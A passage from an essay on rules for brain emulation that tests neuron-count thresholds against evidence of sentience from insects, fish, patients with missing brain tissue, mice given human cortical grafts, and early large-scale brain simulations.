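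The tilapia experiment also shows how much neuron counts can vary within one species. Teles and colleagues divided fish that had hatched within a day or two of each other among four identical tanks holding 15, 30, 60 and 120 fish, with as much food as they wanted. They examined ten fish from each tank at five months and ten more at twelve months. Fish from crowded tanks grew less and had fewer neurons. Across all 80 fish, the count ranged from 584,447 to 16.4 million, a 28-fold difference among adults from the same laboratory stock.

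Under the example size rule, a laboratory could emulate some of these fish but not others, depending on their age and number of tankmates. It is hard to see why growing up in a crowded tank would remove a fish's capacity to suffer.

Zebrafish neuron counts change even more as the fish grow. A seven-day-old larva has about 116,000 neurons in its entire nervous system, according to *Species-specific sensorimotor noise levels explain saccadic suppression strength differences*, so an adult has roughly 25 to 80 times as many. Nobody can make the same comparison for synapses yet. Researchers have imaged a whole larval brain in enough detail to see synapses, but *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) still gives their number only as millions.

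### Where the ranking by count goes wrong

The table gives counts for eleven animals. The second column of figures covers the cortex in mammals and the pallium, the corresponding upper part of the forebrain, in birds and fish. The elephant and human figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), the figures for the two birds from *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz and colleagues, 2016), and the pilot whale figure from *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen and colleagues, 2014). The octopus figure originated with the zoologist J. Z. Young in 1963.

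| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 86 billion (disputed) | 16 billion (disputed) |
| Long-finned pilot whale | no count | 37 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | about 6 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Octopus | about 500 million, most of them in the arms | no pallium |
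| Mouse | about 70 million | 14 million |
| Zebrafish, adult | under 9 million | no count |
| Honeybee | about 960,000 | no pallium |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | no pallium |

When neuron counts differ greatly, species rank roughly as most people would expect, with primates above mice and mice above flies. There is some evidence within a species too. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) compared guppies from lines bred for larger or smaller brains. The lines differed by more than 15% in brain mass relative to body size and had already shown differences in cognitive tests. The larger brains had correspondingly more neurons.

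The elephant is the best-known exception. It has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps because it controls a trunk and communicates by very low-pitched sound. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had earlier proposed that cognitive ability follows the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, which would put the elephant far ahead of humans. They now favour the cortex alone, where humans have about three times as many neurons as the elephant. This revision is reasonable, but it rests on a single elephant and they made it after seeing the result.

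The pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, well above the highest of the three human averages. Body size does not explain this, because the minke whale is larger and has only about 13 billion. Either pilot whales have abilities that nobody has noticed, or cortical neuron count is a poor guide to ability in whales.

Biologists long underestimated crows and parrots, partly because their brains are small. Their neurons turned out to be very densely packed. Estienne and colleagues note that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and a macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium than a macaque has in its cortex. Neuron count is a much better guide to these birds' abilities than brain size, which is a good reason to prefer it if a rule has to use a measure of size.

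Among fish, wiring may matter more to behaviour than the number of brain cells. Some wrasses carry shellfish to a particular rock or coral and smash them open against it, which biologists describe as tool use. One of these species, *Thalassoma hardwicke*, has about 117 million brain cells, not many more than the 101 million of a brown trout, which is not known for using tools. The cleaner wrasse, which biologists credit with punishing cheats, has only 46 million. Estienne and colleagues found that wrasses have thick fibre tracts between the pallium and the inferior lobe, a structure that mammals and birds lack. They found no such tracts in the trout or the zebrafish. The wrasse forebrain does not hold an unusual share of the brain's cells.

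These comparisons are about cognition. Sentience is a separate matter, with less evidence and no agreed ranking to compare with the counts. *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, a survey of the field by the philosopher Ralph Stefan Weir, reports a consensus that mammals, birds and octopuses can feel and that single-celled organisms cannot. Scientists disagree about much of what lies in between. At the extremes, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls attributes sentience only to animals with certain brain mechanisms distinctive of primates, while the psychologist Arthur Reber thinks even bacteria may be sentient.

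All the species in the table that belong to the consensus groups have at least tens of millions of neurons, so a threshold of 10 million would include them. But the consensus was not based on neuron counts, and it extends roughly as far as people are confident in comparing other animals with themselves, so it cannot show that animals with smaller brains feel nothing.

### Synapses in infants and adults

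A limit on synapses would have an odd consequence for humans, because synapses are denser in a young child's frontal cortex than in an adult's. In *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979), the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher reported electron microscope counts of synapses in people who had died at different ages. The density in newborns was already within the adult range. It peaked at one to two years of age, about 50% above the adult average, and then declined until about 16. Children lose synapses because the developing brain removes many of its early connections and strengthens others.

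Because a child's brain is smaller than an adult's, comparing their totals requires volume as well as density. In brain scans, a newborn's brain is about a third of adult volume and a two-year-old's is about four-fifths. Multiplying volume by density gives a rough comparison, if the sampled region is typical of the rest of the cortex.

| Age | Density (adult = 1) | Volume (adult = 1) | Synapses (adult = 100) |
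|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 1.0 | 0.33 | 33 |
| Two years | 1.5 | 0.8 | 120 |
| Adult | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 |

A limit of 110 on this scale would forbid emulating a two-year-old but allow emulating a newborn or an adult, while a limit of 50 would allow only the newborn. No sensible legislator would choose either number, and any limit low enough to restrict emulations of flies or mice would forbid all three. All three are human brains, so differences between species cannot explain the result. Teenagers lose synapses while learning skills such as algebra, so synapse count does not rise steadily with ability.

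It would also be unwise to assume that the newborn feels a third as much as an adult because it has a third of the adult total. Weir writes that doctors before the 1980s commonly operated on newborns without anaesthesia, partly because they assumed that babies felt no meaningful pain. Practice changed in 1987, after mothers campaigned and evidence emerged that included sharp rises in the babies' stress hormones.

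### Experiments on very small brains

A bumblebee has roughly a million neurons, about a tenth of the example limit. In several experiments, bees have shown behaviour that suggests feeling, so a brain well under the limit may still be able to feel.

In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Galpayage Dona and colleagues let 45 bumblebees walk along a clear path to a feeding area, with small wooden balls on either side. The bees had no need to touch the balls, but they left the path and rolled them, some once and one 117 times. In a second experiment, 42 bees had access to two chambers of different colours, one of which always contained balls. When the researchers later removed the balls and let the bees choose a chamber, the bees preferred the colour they associated with balls.

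Rolling a ball earned the bees no food, and food was freely available elsewhere, so the behaviour is hard to explain as a trained trick. The colour test is the stronger evidence, because it suggests that the bees found rolling balls rewarding enough to seek out the place where they had done it. This doesn't establish that they enjoyed it, since a brain might repeat an activity because some internal signal reinforces it, without any pleasure.

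The trade-off between heat and sugar bears more directly on the question of pain. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Gibbons and colleagues offered bees feeders of different colours. Some held a 40% sugar solution, and the others held 10, 20, 30 or 40%. The researchers then heated the first set to a harmful 55°C. The bees mostly avoided the hot feeders when the cool ones were equally sweet, but were more willing to use them when the cool ones held a weaker solution.

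These bees seem to have weighed the heat against the reward, whereas a simple reflex would make a bee withdraw from heat regardless. They used the colours to do this, so they relied on memory as well as on what they felt at the feeder. The researchers concluded that the weighing takes place in the brain. Such trade-offs are one of the standard behavioural criteria for pain in animals that cannot report it.

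Bees can also keep track of small numbers. In *Evidence for counting in insects* (2008), Dacke and Srinivasan trained honeybees to fly down a tunnel and find food beside, for example, the third of several identical landmarks. They kept changing the distances between the landmarks so that the bees could not rely on remembering how far to fly. When the researchers removed the food, the bees still searched near the correct landmark, for numbers up to four.

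Fruit flies have about a seventh as many neurons as honeybees, and researchers can watch those neurons at work. Weir describes a 2015 experiment in which a fly, held in place by a small arm, walked on a polystyrene ball floating on air. The ball's movements steered the fly through a virtual scene, while a microscope recorded its brain activity through proteins that glow when neurons fire. Like a compass, a part of the brain called the central complex tracked the direction the fly was facing as it turned.

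Andrew Barron and Colin Klein, a neuroethologist and a philosopher, used this and other findings in 2016 to argue that an insect's brain serves much the same functions as the vertebrate midbrain. They compare the central complex with a midbrain structure that handles spatial information, and the mushroom bodies, which store memories, with the basal ganglia, which help vertebrates select actions. If the midbrain is enough for basic experience in mammals, insects may have basic experience too. The compass would be only a navigation system if experience needs a cortex or something like it.

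### Counting with four neurons

In 2019, Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka gave a reason for caution in interpreting clever behaviour in insects. They had noticed that bees fly up close and inspect objects one by one, whereas people can take in a group at a glance. Inspecting items in turn makes counting much easier. As the bee passes each item, its view changes from light to dark and back, and its brain only has to tally the changes. Vasas and Chittka built a simulated network that could estimate the number of items this way with only four neurons.

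Results from larval zebrafish may call for similar caution. *Quantity as a Fish Views It* describes an experiment in which researchers showed patterns of dots to eight-day-old larvae and recorded activity across their brains. Some neurons responded more strongly to five dots than to two, even though the researchers controlled for other features of the patterns. Larval zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons, so this result is less impressive when compared with the four-neuron network discussed earlier.

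An animal's ability to count is therefore weak evidence that it feels anything, since a network of four neurons can count and hardly anyone would attribute feelings to it. The heat experiment is open to the same doubt, because a programmer could reproduce the bees' choices with one line of arithmetic that subtracts a penalty for heat from the value of the sugar and picks the feeder with the higher score.

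A fair reply is that the four-neuron network does one thing and needs someone else to supply the right input, while a bee flies, feeds, navigates, learns colours and avoids predators with a single brain, which must decide between these activities from moment to moment. On this view, the evidence for sentience is the whole collection of behaviours and how flexibly the animal moves between them, so showing that a simple system can imitate each one does not refute it. Such imitations do mean that one striking result should count for less than it often does in the press.

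The modelling result raises another problem for a size rule. If so few neurons can perform the task, an observer cannot infer from an animal's behaviour how many neurons that behaviour requires, let alone how many are necessary for feeling.

### What behaviour can and cannot tell an observer

Weir argues that behaviour can mislead observers into seeing awareness where there is none or missing it where it exists. A sleepwalker can unlock doors and make a snack with no awareness of doing so, and a Canadian court acquitted Kenneth Parks of murdering his mother-in-law on the ground that he had been asleep. Kate Bainbridge's doctors thought she was in a vegetative state after an infection inflamed her brain, but when she regained the ability to communicate, she reported that she had been aware for much of the time, frightened and in discomfort.

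Some signs of pain can show how much pain an animal is in only if we are already fairly certain that it is sentient. For example, researchers use a scale to judge a rat's pain from its face, looking for squinting, flattened cheeks and changes in the ears and whiskers. But these movements are reflexes, and Weir points out that the nervous system would produce them even if the rat felt nothing, so the scale cannot show that rats are capable of pain.

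People trust the rat's grimace as a sign of pain because rats are mammals, with brain regions that correspond to those involved in human pain and respond similarly to the same harmful heat. This support is weaker for animals more distantly related to us. For bees it is weak, so most of the argument has to rest on behaviour and on comparisons like Barron and Klein's.

Software has no such relationship to us. A chatbot that describes a toothache learned to do so from people who had one, so its words are poor evidence that it feels pain. An emulation's behaviour is better evidence, because it comes from a copy of the mechanism that produces signs of pain in the animal rather than from training to imitate them. If an emulated bee accepted heat in exchange for sugar, this would be good evidence that the copy was accurate. It would not be independent evidence of feeling, since functionalists and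 sceptics about conscious software would both predict it. The case that an emulated bee feels can therefore be no stronger than the case that a living bee does, and it also depends on whether software can feel.

### The example size rule and the insects

The example size rule allows an emulation of any insect whose neurons have been counted. It would allow ten honeybees or about 70 fruit flies in a single run. It also allows the larval zebrafish and apparently the adult.

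If insects are sentience candidates, as Birch argues adult insects are, then all the insect emulations are false negatives. They are also likely to be the first cases, since the fruit fly is the largest animal with a connectome of its entire brain. A regulator could lower the limit, but it would have to be under 960,000 neurons to stop a honeybee emulation and under about 140,000 to stop a fly emulation. At 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, a model of 100,000 neurons needs at most 3 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. The rule would then cover many student projects and randomly wired test networks, nearly all of them false positives.

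If insects are not sentience candidates, the rule is right to let them through, and the bees' behaviour only shows how much an unfeeling brain can do. Fish are still a problem, because adults of *Danionella translucida*, a tiny transparent relative of the zebrafish, have about 650,000 neurons, according to Marhounová and colleagues, which is fewer than a honeybee has. No neuron limit can therefore match the view that fish can suffer and insects cannot, since any limit low enough to protect *Danionella* also covers the honeybee.

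The example species rule does no better with insects or fish, since it protects only mammals. It also permits emulations of ravens, macaws and octopuses, although Weir lists birds and octopuses among the three groups widely accepted to be sentient. The size rule prohibits all of these emulations. A raven has more than 200 times the permitted number of neurons, and an octopus has about 50 times, or closer to 15 times if the neurons in its arms are excluded.

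## Patients and animals with missing or transplanted brain tissue

People and animals with missing brain tissue are better evidence of what neuron count contributes than comparisons between species, because the number of neurons changes while the species stays the same. A bee and a mouse also differ in their bodies, senses and way of life, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the count. Researchers can also examine living subjects with missing tissue, and some of the people can describe what they feel.

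The effect of losing neurons depends heavily on where they are. *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* (Azevedo et al., 2009), the source of the usual human neuron count, reports 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, 16 billion in the cortex, and about 0.7 billion in the rest of the brain. The rest includes the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, and the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex.

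### People born without a cerebellum

People born without a cerebellum, and so without about 80% of the usual neurons, are very rare. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu et al., 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman who went to a Chinese hospital with dizziness and nausea and said she had never walked steadily. A scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. Her mother recalled that she could not stand unaided until she was four, speak intelligibly until she was six, or walk unaided until she was seven. As an adult she slurred her words slightly and was unsteady on her feet, but she understood her doctors without difficulty. She was married and had a daughter.

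Jonathan Keleher, an American born without a cerebellum, was 33 when Jon Hamilton profiled him in *A Man's Incomplete Brain Reveals Cerebellum's Role In Thought And Emotion* (2015). He had an office job and lived on his own. His speech and walk were slightly unusual, and he lacked the balance to ride a bicycle.

Some older accounts even claimed that people without a cerebellum could move normally. Mitchell Glickstein examined them in *Cerebellar agenesis* (1994) and concluded that this was a medical myth, because the properly documented patients all had trouble with movement. The neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann, who has studied Keleher, argues that the cerebellum also refines thinking and emotion, much as it refines movement. But nobody doubts that Keleher or the Chinese patient is conscious.

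If the strength of feeling rose in proportion to the total number of neurons, the Chinese patient would feel pain about a fifth as strongly as her husband does. Nothing in the case report suggests this, but it is hard to rule out completely, because a person whose feelings had always been faint would have nothing to compare them with. The case also doesn't help find a minimum number of neurons, because she still has around 17 billion, 1,700 times the example limit.

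A defender of neuron counts can reply that only neurons in the cortex should count. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues took this approach when they found that elephants have more neurons than humans because of their huge cerebellum. Patients who lose much of their cortex provide a way to test this reply.

### Living with half a cortex

In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect one side of the cortex, usually to stop severe epilepsy that drugs cannot control. Most patients are children. They lose the use of about 8 billion neurons, half the cortex's total but less than a tenth of the brain's.

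*The cognitive outcome of hemispherectomy in 71 children* (Pulsifer et al., 2004) followed patients from Johns Hopkins Hospital for an average of about five years. By then 65% were free of seizures. Many scored low on cognitive tests, but most had scored about as low before the operation, so the disease that caused the epilepsy probably did more harm than the surgery. Patients typically lose fine control of one hand and sight on one side.

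Some people do very well after a hemispherectomy. Kliemann and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, scanned six adults who had had the operation between the ages of three months and eleven years. The usual networks for vision, movement and attention were recognisable in the remaining hemisphere, and the connections between networks were stronger than in people with two hemispheres. The researchers had picked high-functioning volunteers, so the results don't show how well patients typically do.

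Many surgeons now leave most of the diseased hemisphere in the skull, with its blood supply, and cut only the fibres that connect it to the rest of the brain. The patient keeps nearly all of their neurons, but billions of them no longer exchange signals with the part of the brain that controls speech, sight and movement. In work on hemispherectomy, Blackmon considers whether the isolated half could have experiences of its own that nobody would ever hear about.

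*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex of awake humans* (Colombo et al., 2025) reports scalp recordings of electrical activity from ten children before and after surgery. When the children were awake after the operation, the connected hemisphere showed activity typical of wakefulness, but the isolated one produced large slow waves like those of deep sleep or anaesthesia. This makes experience in the isolated hemisphere less likely, although researchers validated the slow-wave marker on whole brains, and its usual link to consciousness may not hold in an isolated hemisphere. The neuron count would be the same before and after the operation, whether or not the isolated hemisphere is conscious.

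### Children with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, a stroke or infection before birth usually destroys most of both hemispheres, and a sac of fluid takes their place. The brainstem, cerebellum and much of the thalamus typically survive. Many of the children die in infancy, but some live for years with good care.

*Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne, 1999) described four children, aged 5 to 17, with little or no cortex. The children could tell familiar people and places from unfamiliar ones, had favourite pieces of music, responded to others with appropriate emotion and could learn simple associations. These findings challenged doctors' long-held assumption that such children could not be conscious because consciousness requires a cortex. Shewmon and colleagues called the standard diagnosis a self-fulfilling prophecy, because carers who expect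 a child to be permanently unaware give less of the stimulation that might bring out awareness. They suggested that when the cortex fails to develop, lower parts of the brain can take over some of its functions.

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with five families of children with hydranencephaly. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), he reported that the children smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, cried and arched their backs when displeased. He argued that the upper brainstem selects the next action by combining information about the body, its surroundings and its current needs, and that this is enough for a basic form of experience.

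Critics object mainly that scans often show remnants of cortex, and that even small remnants might support some awareness. They also argue that the behaviour may not require experience. People with damage to the visual cortex sometimes point accurately to objects they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight, so lower parts of the brain can evidently guide behaviour without awareness that the person can report. In a published reply, Watkins and Rees (2007) added that the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure central to Merker's account, may be neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness in humans.

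Blindsight is a weaker objection than it looks, because the patients who deny seeing the object are speaking with the help of an intact cortex. Their denial shows only that the information did not reach the part of the brain that produces speech, not what a brain that developed without a cortex would feel. Reports from parents and visitors may be biased, since people who love a child are inclined to find meaning in a smile. Still, the four children in Shewmon's report did more than smile, and a carer who withheld pain relief from such a child because of the critics' arguments would be taking a serious risk.

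The neuron counts don't help settle the dispute. A child with hydranencephaly and a normal cerebellum would have about four times as many neurons as the woman without a cerebellum, who is undoubtedly conscious. The child would have almost no cortical neurons, but Merker and the critics disagree about whether only those matter for consciousness.

### Small injuries to the brainstem

A small injury to the brainstem can cause a coma, depending on its location. *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma* (Parvizi and Damasio, 2003) describes 47 patients with brainstem strokes, nine of whom were in a coma. In the comatose patients, the damage extended into the tegmentum, the rear part of the brainstem. Damage confined to the front of the pons (the bulge in the middle of the brainstem) can instead cause locked-in syndrome, in which a person is awake and aware but almost completely paralysed.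 Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor with this condition, dictated a memoir by blinking.

David Fischer and colleagues (2016) narrowed the location further in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*. They compared 12 brainstem injuries that had caused coma with 24 that had not. One small area in the upper rear of the pons was damaged in ten of the 12 coma patients, but in only one of the other 24.

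The table compares the human cases. Nobody has counted these patients' neurons, so the figures are the average adult count minus the number of neurons normally found in the missing part.

| Condition | Neurons missing | Neurons left | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cerebellum | 69 billion | about 17 billion | not in doubt |
| Half the cortex removed | about 8 billion | about 78 billion | not in doubt |
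| Hydranencephaly | up to 16 billion | about 70 billion or more | disputed |
| Injury to the upper rear of the pons | well under 0.7 billion | over 85 billion | often lost |

The patients with the fewest neurons are clearly conscious, while many of those with the most are in a coma. The location of the neurons explains this pattern better than their number, largely because it determines what they connect to. Cells in the rear of the brainstem send fibres to much of the thalamus and cortex and keep both regions in a state that lets them work together. The cerebellum's modules barely interact, as Tononi points out, so the rest of the brain can work without them, though movement becomes clumsy.

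However, the brainstem might be needed only to switch the cortex on. A coma after a small brainstem injury shows that the cortex needs the brainstem to wake up, but not that the brainstem feels anything by itself. Evidence for that would have to come from brains with a working brainstem but no cortex, which is why hydranencephaly matters so much to the argument. As a precaution, Birch treats a working brainstem in laboratory-grown brain tissue as a warning sign.

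### The limits of case reports

Doctors write up surprising cases, so the published patients are not a representative sample. A woman with no cerebellum who marries and has a child is more likely to be reported than a baby who has the same condition along with several others and dies within weeks. Most of the published patients also lost the tissue before birth or in early childhood, when the rest of the brain can still reorganise. An adult who suddenly lost the same tissue would probably be much worse off.

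Scans can also mislead, because they show volume rather than the number of cells. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet et al., 2007) describes a 44-year-old French civil servant whose skull was largely full of fluid. He was married with two children and had an IQ of 75. The fluid had built up slowly and pressed his brain into a thin layer against the skull. Compressed tissue can hold far more neurons than its volume suggests, so the popular claim that he was missing most of his brain may be wrong.

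All of the patients are human and had far more neurons than the example limit of 10 million, so both example rules would prohibit emulating any of them. The cases are evidence about whether neuron count is a good proxy in general, but they cannot show where to set a limit.

### Mice bred without a cortex

With animals, unlike patients, researchers can choose which brain tissue to remove and compare the animal with others from the same stock. Losing the cortex early in life often has surprisingly little visible effect on rodents. Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, recalled in *Affective Neuroscience* (1998) that he once gave students pairs of rats, one normal and one whose cortex he had removed soon after birth, and that most of the students guessed wrong when asked which was which.

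In September 2026, Kaganovsky and colleagues from Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford University published a study in *Nature* in which they replaced most of the mouse cortex with human brain tissue. In mouse embryos, they deleted a gene that controls the formation of the cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The mice were born with about half the normal brain volume, according to Cottier in *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds*. The researchers called these mice "apallial", meaning without a pallium.

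The mice had lost about 14 million neurons, a fifth of the usual 70 million, along with half their brain volume. Half the volume can hold so few of the neurons because most of a mouse's neurons, like a human's, are small cells packed tightly into the cerebellum. A rule based on brain volume would therefore treat these mice very differently from one based on neuron count.

Knoblich, Helmstaedter and Schäfer (2026), in *Mäuse mit Großhirn aus menschlichen Stammzellen*, a German briefing for journalists, report that apallial mice can breathe, move about, mate and reproduce, and that they sleep and wake in the usual rhythm. They lack complex learning, memory and fine motor coordination. Pașca told NPR that an observer would not be able to tell that half the brain was missing (*Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease*, 2026). Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, who took no part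 in the study, thought the animals had developed other strategies that used the remaining brain tissue. Shewmon and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for children with hydranencephaly.

### Adding human neurons

The human tissue came from organoids, small clumps of brain cells grown from stem cells. The team placed four organoids, each with about 100,000 neurons, in the empty space in each young mouse's skull. Pașca's laboratory had earlier put human organoids into newborn rats with a normal cortex. But human neurons develop at least 20 times more slowly than a mouse's, so a rodent's own cells form most of the available connections first. With the mouse cortex removed, the human neurons did not have to compete with its cells for connections.

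Within a few months the grafts had grown to roughly 4 million neurons. According to EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice's Cortical Tissue*, the mice were 5 to 17 days old at transplant, and brain scans two months later showed a surviving graft in 86% of 29 animals. In seven mice that the team measured at three months, human tissue made up about 92% of the cortical volume. This tissue had fewer than a third as many neurons as the team had removed, because its cells were much less densely packed.

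The grafts grew fibres through the mouse's nervous system as far as the spinal cord. They also produced types of neuron that researchers had struggled to grow in a dish, including some resembling von Economo neurons, which are long and may be important in social behaviour. The team called the grafted animals "xenocortical".

Starr (2026) reports in *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened* that after about six months, the graft still resembled the cortex of a human fetus around the middle of pregnancy and lacked the layers of a mature cortex. Pașca says the layers are missing because transplanted cells cannot detect which direction is up. The slow growth was expected, because human cortical neurons take years to mature, compared with a few weeks for a mouse's, and they still mature at the human pace inside a rodent, according to The Transmitter's *In vivo veritas*.

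### What the grafted mice could do

The researchers tested working memory in ordinary, apallial and xenocortical mice using a Y-shaped maze. A mouse that remembers where it has just been tends to explore somewhere else. Only the ordinary and xenocortical mice did better than chance. The xenocortical mice were also better coordinated in a walking test and interacted more normally with other mice. Pașca said that many of the deficits had gone, and that the human cells were "perhaps contributing" to this.

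Caution is warranted because two groups may have similar scores even when one beats chance and the other does not, if their scores fall just on either side of the threshold. Even a clear difference would not show that the human neurons were processing information for the mouse, since a graft might help in simpler ways, such as by releasing substances that keep nearby mouse cells healthy. The team accepts that the results do not establish whether the grafted neurons were necessary or sufficient for any particular behaviour. Switching off the human neurons while a mouse was in the maze would be a more direct test.

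A low-oxygen test gives some further evidence. The researchers lowered the oxygen gradually for an hour, then kept the mice at 5% oxygen, about a quarter of the normal level, for five hours. Two days later the xenocortical mice walked differently, whereas ordinary mice tolerate such conditions well. If damage to the graft caused the change, the graft must have influenced how the mice walked. But mice without a normal mouse cortex might be more fragile for other reasons.

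Outside experts disagree about how fully the graft became part of the mouse's brain. Scimex's press summary, *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), describes "working connections" to the brain and spinal cord. Knoblich, who works on organoids in Vienna, considers full integration clearly proven. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich accepts that the fibres and connections exist but says they do not prove that the graft and the mouse brain work together, particularly as the graft's activity resembled that of developing tissue. Moritz Helmstaedter, who maps brain connections at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, doubts that anyone can yet say whether the tissue reproduces properties of a human brain or only resembles one superficially.

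Schäfer has the stronger argument, because the earlier rat experiment provided better evidence than the mouse study. Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022), in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, found that touching a rat's whiskers made neurons in the human graft respond. They also trained rats to expect water when light activated the human neurons, and the rats then looked for water when the light came on. Signals therefore passed in both directions between the graft and the rat's brain, and the graft influenced behaviour. The mouse study used a much larger graft but did not demonstrate comparable effects.

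Knoblich agrees with the sceptics, at least about the behaviour. He is astonished by how little a mouse changes when it loses its cortex, and he thinks the human cells restored only a small part of what was missing.

### Fewer neurons, more concern

A xenocortical mouse has about 60 million neurons (an ordinary mouse's 70 million, minus 14 million that are missing, plus 4 million in the human graft). A limit of 65 million neurons would therefore allow an emulation of the xenocortical mouse but forbid one of the ordinary mouse. The example limit of 10 million would forbid both, but it would allow a model of the human graft alone.

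The study received more ethical scrutiny than ordinary mouse research, which uses enormous numbers of animals under routine review. Stanford's committees on stem cells and animal care reviewed the work, the team consulted bioethicists beforehand, and a specially convened external committee, which included patient representatives, advised on how far the experiments should go. The people who donated the original cells had agreed to their use in transplantation research. Knoblich called the ethical review exemplary, but thinks that similar experiments in primates would be extremely hard to justify at present. The researchers want ethicists to be involved before anyone lets a graft mature for longer or tries the method in primates.

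More concern about an animal does not mean that it is more sentient. Some of the concern is surely a reaction to the word "human", and 4 million immature neurons without proper layers are a poor reason to expect a humanlike mind in a mouse. Pașca's view is that "these are still mice". But people also reasonably worry about things that a neuron count leaves out, namely which cells the graft contains, what they connect to and what they could become in a larger or longer-lived animal.

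Some experts do consider size. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely is not yet worried about brain organoids, but in Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* he imagines connecting 20 of them into something about the size of a mouse brain, and points out that mice almost certainly feel pain. He specifies that someone would have to create and select the 20 carefully, so he isn't relying on size alone. Twenty pieces of cerebellum would give less reason to expect pain than a set that included a brainstem.

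### Stopping at six months

The team ended the experiments when the human cells were about six months old. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University and an unpaid member of the external ethics board, told NPR that the team aimed to stop before markers of consciousness, or consciousness itself, might emerge. The human cells had not yet formed a connection in the mouse's brain that researchers who study human development regard as a hallmark of consciousness.

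In work on human fetuses, this usually means the connection from the thalamus to the cortex, which begins to function at around 24 weeks of pregnancy. If the board meant the same connection, its limit is hard to apply consistently, because Revah and colleagues had already found that human grafts in rats received signals from the rats' thalamus. A link between a rat's thalamus and a patch of human tissue may mean much less than the same link in a fetus, but then it is unclear why experiments in mice should stop at that point.

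Farahany agrees with the decision to stop but questions the criterion for it. She asks whether it is right to end a study because an animal is on its way to becoming conscious, and whether an animal with that potential has different interests or rights from one without it. The philosopher Andrea Lavazza raises a related worry in the title of a blog post about these mice, *When sentience becomes a moving target* (Lavazza, 2026). A graft that keeps growing can cross a line after a committee has approved the experiment, so a single check at the start is not enough.

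The case for the six-month limit also depends on the dispute about hydranencephaly. If the cortex is necessary for experience, an apallial mouse feels nothing, and stopping early makes sense because a maturing graft might turn an unfeeling animal into one that can suffer. If Merker is right that the brainstem is sufficient, the mouse could already feel pain before it received any human cells, and the limit would prevent only some additional, more human kind of experience. In that case, the animal's welfare during the breeding, the surgery and the five hours of low oxygen deserves at least as much attention as the age of the graft.

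## Simulations that have reached animal and human neuron counts

Pașca's team ended its mouse experiment with about 4 million human neurons in the grafts. In 2005, researchers ran a software simulation with more neurons than the human brain's 86 billion, and several groups have reached similar numbers since. Most of these simulations would break the example size rule, but none of the models with as many neurons as a mammal's brain behaves like an animal.

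### One second in fifty days

Eugene Izhikevich, a mathematician then at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, finished the first such simulation on 27 October 2005. The model had 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses, according to his account, reposted as *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*. It represented a sheet of cortex 30 centimetres square and the parts of the thalamus that exchange signals with it. A cluster of 27 ordinary processors took 50 days to compute one second of activity, so the model ran about 4.3 million times slower than a brain.

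During that second, the model produced alpha and gamma rhythms, regular waves of activity also recorded in living brains. But Gruber (2013), who reproduces the institute's description in *large brain simulations*, reports that the anatomy came from a smaller model of cat visual cortex. He also reports that the enlarged version, which had a human neuron count, left out plasticity, the changes in synapse strength that underlie learning.

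Izhikevich claimed to have simulated a model the size of a human brain, not a human brain itself. The run was useful mainly for showing how much computing such a model needs.

### The "cat-scale" dispute

IBM attracted far more attention in November 2009 with a smaller model. Dharmendra Modha's team was working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, which wanted computer chips inspired by the brain. In his blog's *Archives for 2009*, Modha (2009) announced a simulation with 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses that exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. The largest model had exactly 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses. It ran on 147,456 processors, at least 83 times slower than real time.

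The neurons followed simple equations, and much of the wiring followed statistics from a detailed study of cat cortex. Unlike those in Izhikevich's model, the synapses changed strength with use. In one demonstration, the researchers stimulated the model with the shape of the IBM logo, and activity spread through the layers of simulated cortex much as it does in real tissue. Modha warned that the model was not learning the logo and that the cat-scale simulation did not behave like a cat.

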